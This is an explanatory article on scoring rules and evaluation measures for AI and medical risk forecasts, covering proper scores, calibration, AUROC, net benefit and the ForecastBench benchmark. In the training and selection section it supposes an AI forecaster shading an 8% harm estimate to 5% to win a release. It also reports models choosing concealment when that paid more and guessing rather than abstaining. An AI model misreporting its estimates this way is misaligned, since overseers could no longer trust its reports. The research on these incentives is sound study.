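# Choosing a scoring rule for AI systems' risk estimates

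## What a scoring rule asks a forecaster to report

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Weather services and medical researchers use scoring rules to compare forecasts, and AI developers use them to compare and train systems. Scores are usually penalties, so lower is better unless noted. A forecaster who is unsure and wants a good score must choose a single number to report. The best choice depends on the formula, and for rare harms the best numbers under different formulas can differ greatly.

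Take a system that estimates a 10% chance that some harm will happen. Write p for that chance and r for the number the system reports, and code the outcome as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the score is the absolute error, meaning the distance between report and outcome. With probability p the harm happens and the error is 1 − r. With probability 1 − p it does not, and the error is r. The expected error is therefore

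p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

When p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so any increase in r worsens the expected score and the best report is 0. At p = 10%, the expected error is 0.1 + 0.8r, which is 0.18 for an honest report of 10% and 0.10 for a report of 0. A system with an estimate of 49% would also do best by reporting 0, and one with an estimate of 51% would do best by reporting 1.

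Now square the distance. The expected score becomes

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under squared error, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on r, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports p. If p is 10%, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.09, against 0.10 for reporting 0. Rounding p down to zero raises the expected score by p², which is one millionth for a one-in-a-thousand harm. Squared error therefore gives forecasters of rare harms only a weak incentive to report honestly.

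The same thing happens with amounts. Suppose a loss is 0 with 90% probability and 100 with 10% probability. We can compare the expected scores of three reports under four formulas. The "right-or-wrong" score is 0 for an exactly correct report and 1 for any other. The 95% quantile score adds 0.95 for each unit the report is below the loss and 0.05 for each unit it is above.

| Score | Report 0 | Report 10 | Report 100 | Best report |
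|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 10 | 18 | 90 | 0 |
| Squared error | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 95% quantile score | 9.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Right-or-wrong | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Forecasters with the same knowledge would therefore report 0, 10 or 100, depending on the scoring rule, without lying or being mistaken.

### Statistics, consistent scores and proper scores

Each of those numbers is an accurate summary of the same uncertainty. A statistic, in the sense that matters here, is a single number that summarises a probability distribution; technical papers call it a functional. For the loss above, the mean is 10, the median is 0, the most likely value is 0 and the 95% quantile is 100. (A quantile at level α is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α, and the median is the quantile at 50%.)

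A score is consistent for a statistic if, whatever the forecaster's distribution, no other report has a better expected score than that statistic. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes this as E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y), where t is the statistic, x is any other report, Y is the uncertain outcome, and lower scores are better. The score is strictly consistent if every other report does worse. A statistic is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent score exists for it. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, but some statistics are not, including expected shortfall, which banks use to describe their worst losses.

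The general quantile score has a short formula. For a report x and an outcome y it is

- (1 − α)(x − y) if y falls below x,
- α(y − x) otherwise.

To see why this score leads to the α-quantile, consider a small increase in the report. It increases the score by (1 − α) per unit if the outcome lies below the report and reduces it by α per unit if the outcome lies above. These effects balance on average where the outcome has probability α of lying below the report. At α = 50%, the score is half the absolute error and the best report is the median. In the 0-or-100 example, the best report jumps from 0 for every level below 90% to 100 for every level above. A risk manager who asked for the 89% quantile would therefore get 0, while one who asked for the 91% quantile would get 100.

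Absolute and squared error are only the best-known members of two large families. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the mean exactly when some convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards, generates it. With φ′ for the slope of that graph, a report x and an outcome y then get the score

φ(y) − [φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x)].

This is the height of the curve at the outcome above the tangent line drawn at the report. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Another member of the family, for quantities that cannot be negative, is y log(y/x) − y + x. For the loss of 0 or 100, the best report under this score is also 10, but a report of 0 has an infinite expected penalty, whereas under squared error it only raises the expected penalty from 900 to 1,000. Two scores can therefore have the same best report but penalize other reports very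 differently. The corresponding family for quantiles, which Gneiting credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), replaces x and y in the quantile score with g(x) and g(y), where g is any function that never decreases.

Consistency applies when a forecaster reports a single number, and propriety is the matching idea when the forecaster reports a whole probability distribution. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. For a yes-or-no event the two ideas coincide, because a single probability describes the whole distribution and is also the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1.

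Two strictly proper scores are very common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. The log score is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is also lowest at r = p. The two scores differ when a harm happens after a forecast near zero. The Brier score barely changes between a forecast of 1% (0.980) and one of 0.1% (0.998), while the log score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Each further tenfold reduction in the forecast adds 2.3 to the log score, and a forecast of exactly 0 makes it infinite.

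Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of Savage's result for probabilities, which includes a recipe for building proper scores. They count in rewards, so higher scores are better in this paragraph. The recipe starts with any strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports r, the reward depends on the tangent to the curve at r. It is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. A forecaster whose true probability is p then expects a reward equal to the tangent's height at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, and a tangent to a strictly convex curve touches it at only one point, so the forecaster gets the highest expected reward, G(p), only by reporting r = p. Each such curve gives a different strictly proper score. The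 curve x² − x gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives the log score with its sign reversed.

Only a strictly proper score makes a forecaster expect to do worse whenever it misreports its probability. Suppose a system states a probability, and the scorer rounds it to yes or no at 50% and marks it right or wrong. This score is proper, because an honest forecaster cannot do better by misreporting. It is not strictly proper, because a forecaster with a true estimate of 10% loses nothing by stating 40% or 0%. An evaluation can therefore use a proper score and still give the system no reason to report its exact probability, which is the number a risk manager wants.

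Strict propriety also does not settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better. If both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, every consistent score ranks the better-informed one higher. Real forecasters rarely make ideal use of what they know, so the ranking can depend on the score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains that this happens because each consistent score is a weighted sum over decision thresholds, and different scores weight the thresholds differently.

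### Naming the statistic or disclosing the score

People often ask forecasters for a "prediction" or a "best estimate" without saying which statistic they want, and choose an error measure afterwards. Gneiting argues that this practice is not meaningful and can be fixed in two ways. The person asking can disclose the score beforehand, so that the forecaster can work out the best report. Or they can name an elicitable statistic, such as the mean, and evaluate the reports with a score that is consistent for it.

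Gneiting supports the argument with a simulation of forecasts of a daily asset value. He generates each value by squaring a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day. Most values are small, but a few are very large. A "statistician" knows the process exactly and forecasts the true mean for each day. An "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scores 100,000 forecasts from each using four measures: absolute error, squared error, absolute percentage error (the absolute error divided by the outcome) and relative error (the absolute error divided by the forecast).

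| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats the optimist and the pessimist, who know nothing, only under squared error, which is consistent for the mean. Of these three, the pessimist wins under absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist wins under relative error. The last row belongs to "Mr. Bayes", who has the same knowledge as the statistician but also knows in advance which score will be used. He matches or beats everyone in every column. He reports the mean under squared error, 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean under relative error. Under absolute percentage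 error he reports a number as close to zero as he can, 0.0000000001 in the simulation, because for this quantity the expected score keeps improving as the forecast shrinks.

Gneiting's simulation shows the mismatch clearly because the outcome is strongly skewed, which separates the mean from the median. For a symmetric quantity, such as a temperature forecast with equal room for error in both directions, the two coincide and the mismatch would matter little. Rare harms, however, are extremely skewed. The error measures in the simulation are also common. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, the measure under which a forecast near zero was optimal.

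### Calibration and discrimination

Many evaluations of AI systems report measures of forecast quality that are not proper scores, including measures of calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events given a forecast of 10% happen. To compute the usual measure, the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability (often fifteen bins of equal width), takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the bin. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank cases where the event happens above cases where it does not. Evaluators often measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a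 randomly chosen case with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases end in harm, a base rate of 10%. A forecaster who says 10% for every case is perfectly calibrated, because the average forecast matches the observed frequency, but the forecasts are useless for telling one case from another. A second forecaster picks out 200 riskier cases, of which 80 end in harm, and gives them 40%. The other 800, of which 20 end in harm, get 2.5%. A third forecaster finds the same two groups but states probabilities a hundred times too low.

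| Forecasts | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every case | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 40% for the riskier group, 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| 0.4% for the riskier group, 0.025% for the rest | 0.099 | 0.83 | 0.099 |

Calibration error cannot distinguish the informed forecaster from the one who always reports the base rate, and AUROC cannot distinguish the informed forecaster from the one whose estimates are a hundred times too low. The Brier score ranks the informed forecaster first, the base-rate forecaster second, and the one with the low estimates last.

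Always reporting the base rate can produce a lower calibration error than reporting honestly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event has its own true probability, between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who always states the true probability has an error of at least one third, however large the sample. This is because no two of the honest forecasts are equal, so each is in a group of its own, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. The paper also shows that, for the calibration measures it examines, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

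They also construct a measure that avoids this problem. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a randomly placed boundary, squares the total gap between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, and averages over all possible boundaries. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Until evaluators adopt such a measure, the expected calibration error is a reasonable check on systems that haven't been optimised to reduce it, but a bad optimisation target. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, reports this error alongside the Brier and log scores, and warns that a classifier that ignores its inputs can reach zero calibration error.

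### Training, selection and announcement

The arithmetic above assumes a forecaster who wants the best expected score. A score can shape what an AI system reports whether or not the system wants anything. A developer may train the system on the score, choose among finished systems by their scores, or tell the system how it will be scored and let it reason about the consequences.

Training is the most direct of these. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistical version, which chooses the model parameters with the best average on a strictly proper score over the data. As the data grow, the chosen parameters approach the true ones, provided the model can represent the truth. The first stage of training a language model already follows this pattern with the log score, because the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each next word. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training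 language models to forecast events, notes that proper scores suit the task because they require only the stated probability and the eventual outcome, not the true probability. A developer who trained on absolute error would be training the system to say 0 about every harm less likely than not. Proper scores don't have that defect, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that they are not interchangeable in training.

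Choosing between finished systems can favour misreporting even if no system was trained to misreport. Suppose one system reports its 10% estimates as 10% and another rounds them down to 0. An evaluator who ranks them by absolute error will keep the one that rounds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, find the same pattern in ordinary question answering. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

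They then tried a simple remedy on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Both errors and accuracy fell, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject the improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers as simply right or wrong.

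Their proposed fix applies Gneiting's disclosure to machines by announcing the score, with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the question. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. When the prompt stated the grading, GPT-5-mini had higher accuracy than o4-mini.

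It is less clear whether announcing a proper score changes the probabilities that models state. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in four medical settings, with 200 cases in each. They used an ordinary prompt, then one that said the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, shifted considerably more. A small shift could mean either that the models were already stating their best estimates or that they did not take the announcement into account. All of these are 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

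An experiment with explicit rewards suggests limited reasoning about incentives, at least in the models it covered. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave language models a menu of possible reports about what had influenced an answer, along with the rule for auditing those reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest reward, whether that meant honesty or concealment. When they had to work out the rewards from the description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often in the cases where it had the highest reward.

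Feedback may matter as well as the announcement. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), models had to state how reliable another participant's reports were. They often declined and treated the reports as worthless. In one configuration, they did this for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals. The researchers then scored the stated reliability over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and as white, with identical records, was below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

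A proper score guarantees honesty only if the report has no other consequences for the forecaster. Suppose a developer will release a model only if a forecasting system puts the chance of serious harm at 5% or less, and the system's estimate is 8%. Under the Brier score, reporting 5% raises its expected penalty by 0.03², or 0.0009. If training has also given the system a stake in the release worth more than that, it does better by reporting 5%. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that reporting stays honest only if the approval rule is a straight-line function of the report, and that the approval rule that best serves welfare is never a straight line when perfect screening is attainable. Their remedy is to accept some distortion and allow for it. An approver who knows what approval is worth to the agent can set the cutoff where the expected penalty for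 bluffing equals that value. Under any strictly proper score, the approvals are then the same as if the approver could see the agents' beliefs.

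## Medical risk models: performance measures that favour wrong probabilities

Doctors use risk models to decide whom to treat, and researchers can evaluate those models with dozens of measures. Some common measures give a better result to a model that outputs wrong probabilities than to one that outputs the true ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 measures on behalf of STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on analysing observational data. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the journal version as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

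They rated each measure on two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that a wrong model cannot beat the true one on average. It should also have a clear purpose, either to describe only statistical accuracy or to weigh the consequences of wrong decisions correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither.

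| What the measure describes | Measures rated | Met both criteria | Examples that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients (discrimination) | 3 | 1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 | None |
| Overall closeness of probabilities to outcomes | 9 | 7 | Mean absolute error |
| Correct classification at a threshold | 11 | 0 | Accuracy, F1, sensitivity |
| Value for decisions | 3 | 3 | None |

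The review's calibration ratings look too generous. It lists the expected calibration error as strictly proper, even though a model can bring that error to zero by always predicting the base rate. The simulation that illustrates the ratings does not include such a model.

### A decision threshold for ovarian tumours

The review's running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 other women, 434 (49%) of whom had a malignant tumour. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low on average, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

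Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced operation, which suits a malignant tumour, and a conservative one. Guidelines often recommend the advanced operation when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. To see what that threshold implies, write B for the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with a malignant tumour and H for its harm to a woman with a benign one. If the probability of malignancy is p, advanced surgery is worthwhile when

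pB > (1 − p)H.

At the decision threshold t the two sides are equal, so H/B = t/(1 − t). For t = 10%, H/B = 1/9, so a surgeon who uses this threshold will accept up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each cancer that gets one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% (up to 19 unneeded operations per cancer) and 40% (up to three for every two cancers).

Net benefit turns this exchange rate into a performance measure. Count each needed operation (a true positive) as 1 and subtract H/B, or t/(1 − t), for each unneeded one (a false positive). Dividing by the number of patients N gives

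net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the advanced operation and 0 for giving it to nobody. Compared with giving it to everyone, ADNEX spared 296 women with benign tumours the operation but missed 20 malignant tumours. This threshold counts nine unnecessary operations as equal to one missed cancer, so sparing 296 women is equivalent to detecting about 33 cancers, and the net gain is about 13 cancers among 894 women. That is a modest improvement for a model with an AUROC of 0.91. The model had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

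Net benefit also reflects errors in the scale of the probabilities, which don't affect AUROC. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, no woman would have a stated risk above 1%. Surgeons using the 10% threshold would then give the conservative operation to all 434 women with cancer. The AUROC would still be 0.91, but the net benefit would fall to 0.

### Why F1 and accuracy reward distorted risks

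Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model puts in the right group. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the disease with the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. In terms of counts, where FN stands for missed cases (false negatives), it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Van Calster and colleagues tested the measures on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They calculated each risk from four patient characteristics, and 30.4% of patients had the event. The decision threshold was 10%. They compared the true probabilities with those from ten wrong models over 2,000 data sets of 1,000 patients each. Some of the wrong models pushed probabilities towards the extremes. One of these divided every risk below the base rate by ten, so 20% became 2%. For every risk above the base rate, it divided the distance to 100% by ten, so 50% became 95%.

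The table gives the average results. Its last row is derived from the base rate alone. Higher values are better for every measure except the Brier score.

| Stated risks | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| Odds of the event cut to 37% of their true value | 0.611 | 0.559 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Pushed to extremes, split at the base rate | 0.678 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
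| Pushed to extremes, split at 50% | 0.737 | 0.437 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Pushed to extremes, split at 10% | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.231 |
| Base rate for every patient | 0.304 | 0.466 | 0.212 | 0.227 |

A researcher who chose by F1 would reject the true model in favour of one that pushes risks away from the base rate towards the extremes. That model has a worse Brier score than giving everyone the base rate (0.270 against 0.212). Its net benefit is also lower than that of treating everyone, so patients would be better off without it. A researcher who chose by accuracy would pick the model that splits at 50%, which has the lowest net benefit in the table.

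This happens because the two measures ignore how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the threshold reflects. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk. An estimate of 20% puts the patient above the 10% threshold, which is the right classification only 20% of the time. An estimate of 2% puts the patient below it, which is right 80% of the time, so the wrong estimate has the higher expected accuracy. But if a missed case is nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 without treatment and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with it. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, which is right only when the threshold is 50%.

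F1 also has a hidden threshold. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged patients, divided by the number of flagged patients plus the number of patients with the event. Flagging one more patient with risk p therefore adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. With an F1 of about 0.56, the measure improves when the model flags only patients above roughly 28%, regardless of how harmful a missed case is. The distorted model that splits at 30.4% comes close to this. Its accuracy and F1 match those of the true model at a threshold of 30.4%, so the distortion has the same effect on classification as tripling the threshold.

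Mean absolute error also favoured distorted risks. It was 0.354 for the true risks and 0.282 for the risks pushed away from 50% towards 0 or 1. As the previous section explained, reporting 0 or 1 for a patient minimises the expected absolute error.

Van Calster and colleagues saw a similar effect in real patients when they corrected ADNEX. They refitted two parameters to raise its probabilities, which improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 0.794 to 0.691 and F1 from 0.818 to 0.756. The higher probabilities moved more women above the 10% threshold, so missed cancers fell from 20 to about 7 while unneeded advanced operations rose from 164 to about 269. Accuracy fell because this added 92 errors overall. But a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unneeded operation, so detecting 13 more cancers slightly outweighs 105 more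 unneeded operations, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. They fitted and scored the correction on the same women, which slightly overstates the corrected model's performance but cannot explain why accuracy and F1 fell.

These measures are still standard in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers at those two conferences used it. AUROC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper score such as the Brier or log score.

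### Rare diseases and the precision-recall curve

Some researchers also object that AUROC can make a model for a rare disease look better than it is, and they recommend the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it summarises it. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) write in *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to evaluate diagnostic AI, that ROC curves can look optimistic when one outcome is much rarer than the other, and that precision-recall curves are often more informative for rare conditions.

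Suppose 100 people in 100,000 have a disease, and a model flags 90 of them along with 5% of the healthy people. The model would look excellent on a ROC curve, with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. But its precision would be only 1.8%, because 4,995 of the 5,085 people it flags are healthy.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading. It describes how well a model ranks patients, whether the disease is common or rare. The area under the precision-recall curve tends to be lower for rare diseases because it measures something else. It depends on the base rate and has no clear interpretation. It also ignores true negatives, the healthy people the model correctly classifies as low risk, although sparing them treatment is part of a medical model's value. Van Calster and colleagues add that the rarity of a disease in the population is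 separate from the harm of a missed case or a false alarm, which depends on the decision.

Net benefit is positive exactly when TP/FP exceeds t/(1 − t), that is, when precision exceeds the threshold t. The made-up model, with its 1.8% precision, is therefore useful to doctors who would act at a 1% risk, with a net benefit of about 40 cases per 100,000 people, but harmful if they would act only at 10%. The critics of AUROC are right that precision matters and that AUROC doesn't show it. However, the area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall without taking into account what level of risk justifies treatment. Like AUROC, it stays the same if every risk is divided by 100.

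### Proper scores as sums of decision costs

Net benefit evaluates a model at one threshold, whereas proper scores combine results from many thresholds. Suppose an untreated disease causes 1 unit of harm, and treatment prevents that harm but has side effects that cause t units of harm to anyone treated. Treating a patient with the disease then reduces harm by 1 − t, and treating a healthy patient increases it by t, so treatment becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease reaches t. Compared with a perfect decision, a missed case adds 1 − t units of harm and a false alarm adds t.

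Now let t vary, because patients or doctors differ. A model that states a risk r leads to a missed case at every threshold above r if the patient has the disease, and to a false alarm at every threshold up to r if the patient does not. Give each threshold a weight w(t) and add up the costs. The total for one patient is

- the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from r to 1 if the event happens,
- the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to r if it does not.

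Setting w(t) to 2 at every threshold gives totals of (1 − r)² and r², which is the Brier score. Setting w(t) to 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln r and −ln(1 − r), the log score. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. Flores and colleagues credit Shuford and colleagues (1966) with the integral and Schervish (1989) with interpreting it as a collection of decisions with different losses. Shen, who worked with Andreas Buja on the theory, added in 2005 that the weights reflect which thresholds matter to the evaluator.

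The same sum shows why stating the true risk minimises the expected loss. For a patient with true risk p, the expected loss is p(1 − t) without treatment and (1 − p)t with it, a difference of p − t. A model that states a risk r below p gives the wrong advice at every threshold t between r and p, which adds p − t to the expected loss at each. The total added loss is the integral of (p − t)w(t) from r to p. With a constant weight of 2, this is (p − r)², the penalty for misreporting under the Brier score. A score built this way is strictly proper if no interval of thresholds has zero weight.

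Net benefit is proper but not strictly proper, because it puts all its weight on one threshold. In the simulation above, pushing risks to extremes on either side of the 10% threshold left every patient on the correct side. Net benefit was therefore the same as for the true risks, 0.231, although the Brier score rose from 0.177 to 0.442.

Choosing between proper scores therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The Brier score gives 9% of its total weight to thresholds between 1% and 10%, and 0.9% to those between 0.1% and 1%. The log score gives these two ranges almost equal weight, so it penalizes errors among small risks much more heavily than the Brier score does.

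Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, connect these sums to the plots that medical researchers already use. Plotting a model's cost against the threshold gives a Brier curve, and the area under it is the Brier score. Replacing FN with the number of patients who have the event minus TP shows that

net benefit = base rate − cost/(1 − t).

At any single threshold, net benefit and the Brier curve rank the same model first. The rankings can differ when a researcher averages over several thresholds, because net benefit divides each cost by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, and so gives more weight to errors at high thresholds. Net benefit holds the value of a needed treatment fixed as the threshold changes, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative fixed. Millard and colleagues advise researchers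 to derive the weights from the clinical situation when neither assumption fits.

### Is the Brier score suitable for medicine?

The best-known objection to the Brier score in medicine comes from Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal unless found early, but has a mild treatment. One test finds 95% of cases and clears 50% of healthy patients. Another finds 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy patients. The first test is preferable because missing a case is far worse than treating someone unnecessarily, but the second gets the better Brier score.

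| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test that finds 95% of cases | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Test that clears 95% of healthy patients | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |

The Brier scores for the two tests treat each result as a probability equal to the share of patients with that result who have the disease. The tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is at least as good at every higher threshold. The Brier score favours the specific test because it gives those higher thresholds 80% of its weight, although a doctor in this situation would act at about 5%.

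Assel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use net benefit instead. Flores and colleagues reply that the objection applies to the weights, not to proper scores as such. They propose a bounded Brier score that averages the loss only over a plausible range of thresholds. The calculation moves every forecast outside the range to the nearest end, takes the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average loss, up to a constant factor. On the examples of Assel and colleagues, its rankings closely follow those by net benefit at 5%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a broader class of scores that weight thresholds by their clinical consequences, and applies it to data on men under surveillance for prostate cancer.

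Flores and colleagues show that the range of thresholds included in the score can change which model scores best. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but sources variously put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which its developers had tuned to a 2% threshold. Over all thresholds, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The score bounded to that range is the better guide if the model's only use is to decide on tamoxifen. It is no evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate outside the range, so a doctor should not use the tuned model to tell a patient her risk.

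*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) defends the Brier score while accepting part of the criticism. If a patient's true risk is 10%, the expected Brier score is 0.100 for a forecast of 0 and 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. Lower is better, so the score favours the forecast of 0, though many people would prefer a model that overstates the risk to one that rules the event out. The forecast of 0 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds below 10%, and the forecast of 25% does so at thresholds between 10% and 25%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the errors in the second range count for more. A doctor with a 5% threshold would still be better served by the forecast of 25%. The log score also ranks that forecast higher, because a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty.

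Hoessly mainly warns against comparing Brier scores between groups of patients. Even perfect forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.25 if every patient has a 50% risk, and of 0 if half the patients are certain to have the event and half are certain not to. Both groups have the same base rate, so adjusting for the base rate does not make their scores comparable. Hoessly recommends comparing models only on the same patients, reporting the uncertainty of the scores, and adding measures of calibration and net benefit.

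van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from a similar simulation. It gave 100,000 simulated patients exactly correct risks and varied only how those risks were spread. With a bell-shaped spread around 50%, the perfect model had an AUROC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.23. With most risks near 0 or 1, it had 0.93 and 0.10. Researchers often call an AUROC above 0.8 good, so by that convention they would be disappointed by a model that could not be improved. van Dalen argues that calibration should decide whether a risk model is fit for use.

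However, a constant base-rate forecast would pass that test, and the spread of risks also depends on the patient information a model uses. A second model that uses an informative blood test will spread the same patients' risks more widely, and its better Brier score then reflects the added information. For validating a single model, Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the stated risks, and treat the Brier score as optional. They consider proper overall scores more useful for choosing between models.

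## ForecastBench: a readable score that is not a proper one

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with human "superforecasters" on questions about the future. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes its original design. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model cannot have memorised them. The benchmark's basic measure is the Brier score, which is strictly proper. In March 2026 the institute began to publish a more readable version of the score, which it at first wrongly described as strictly proper too.

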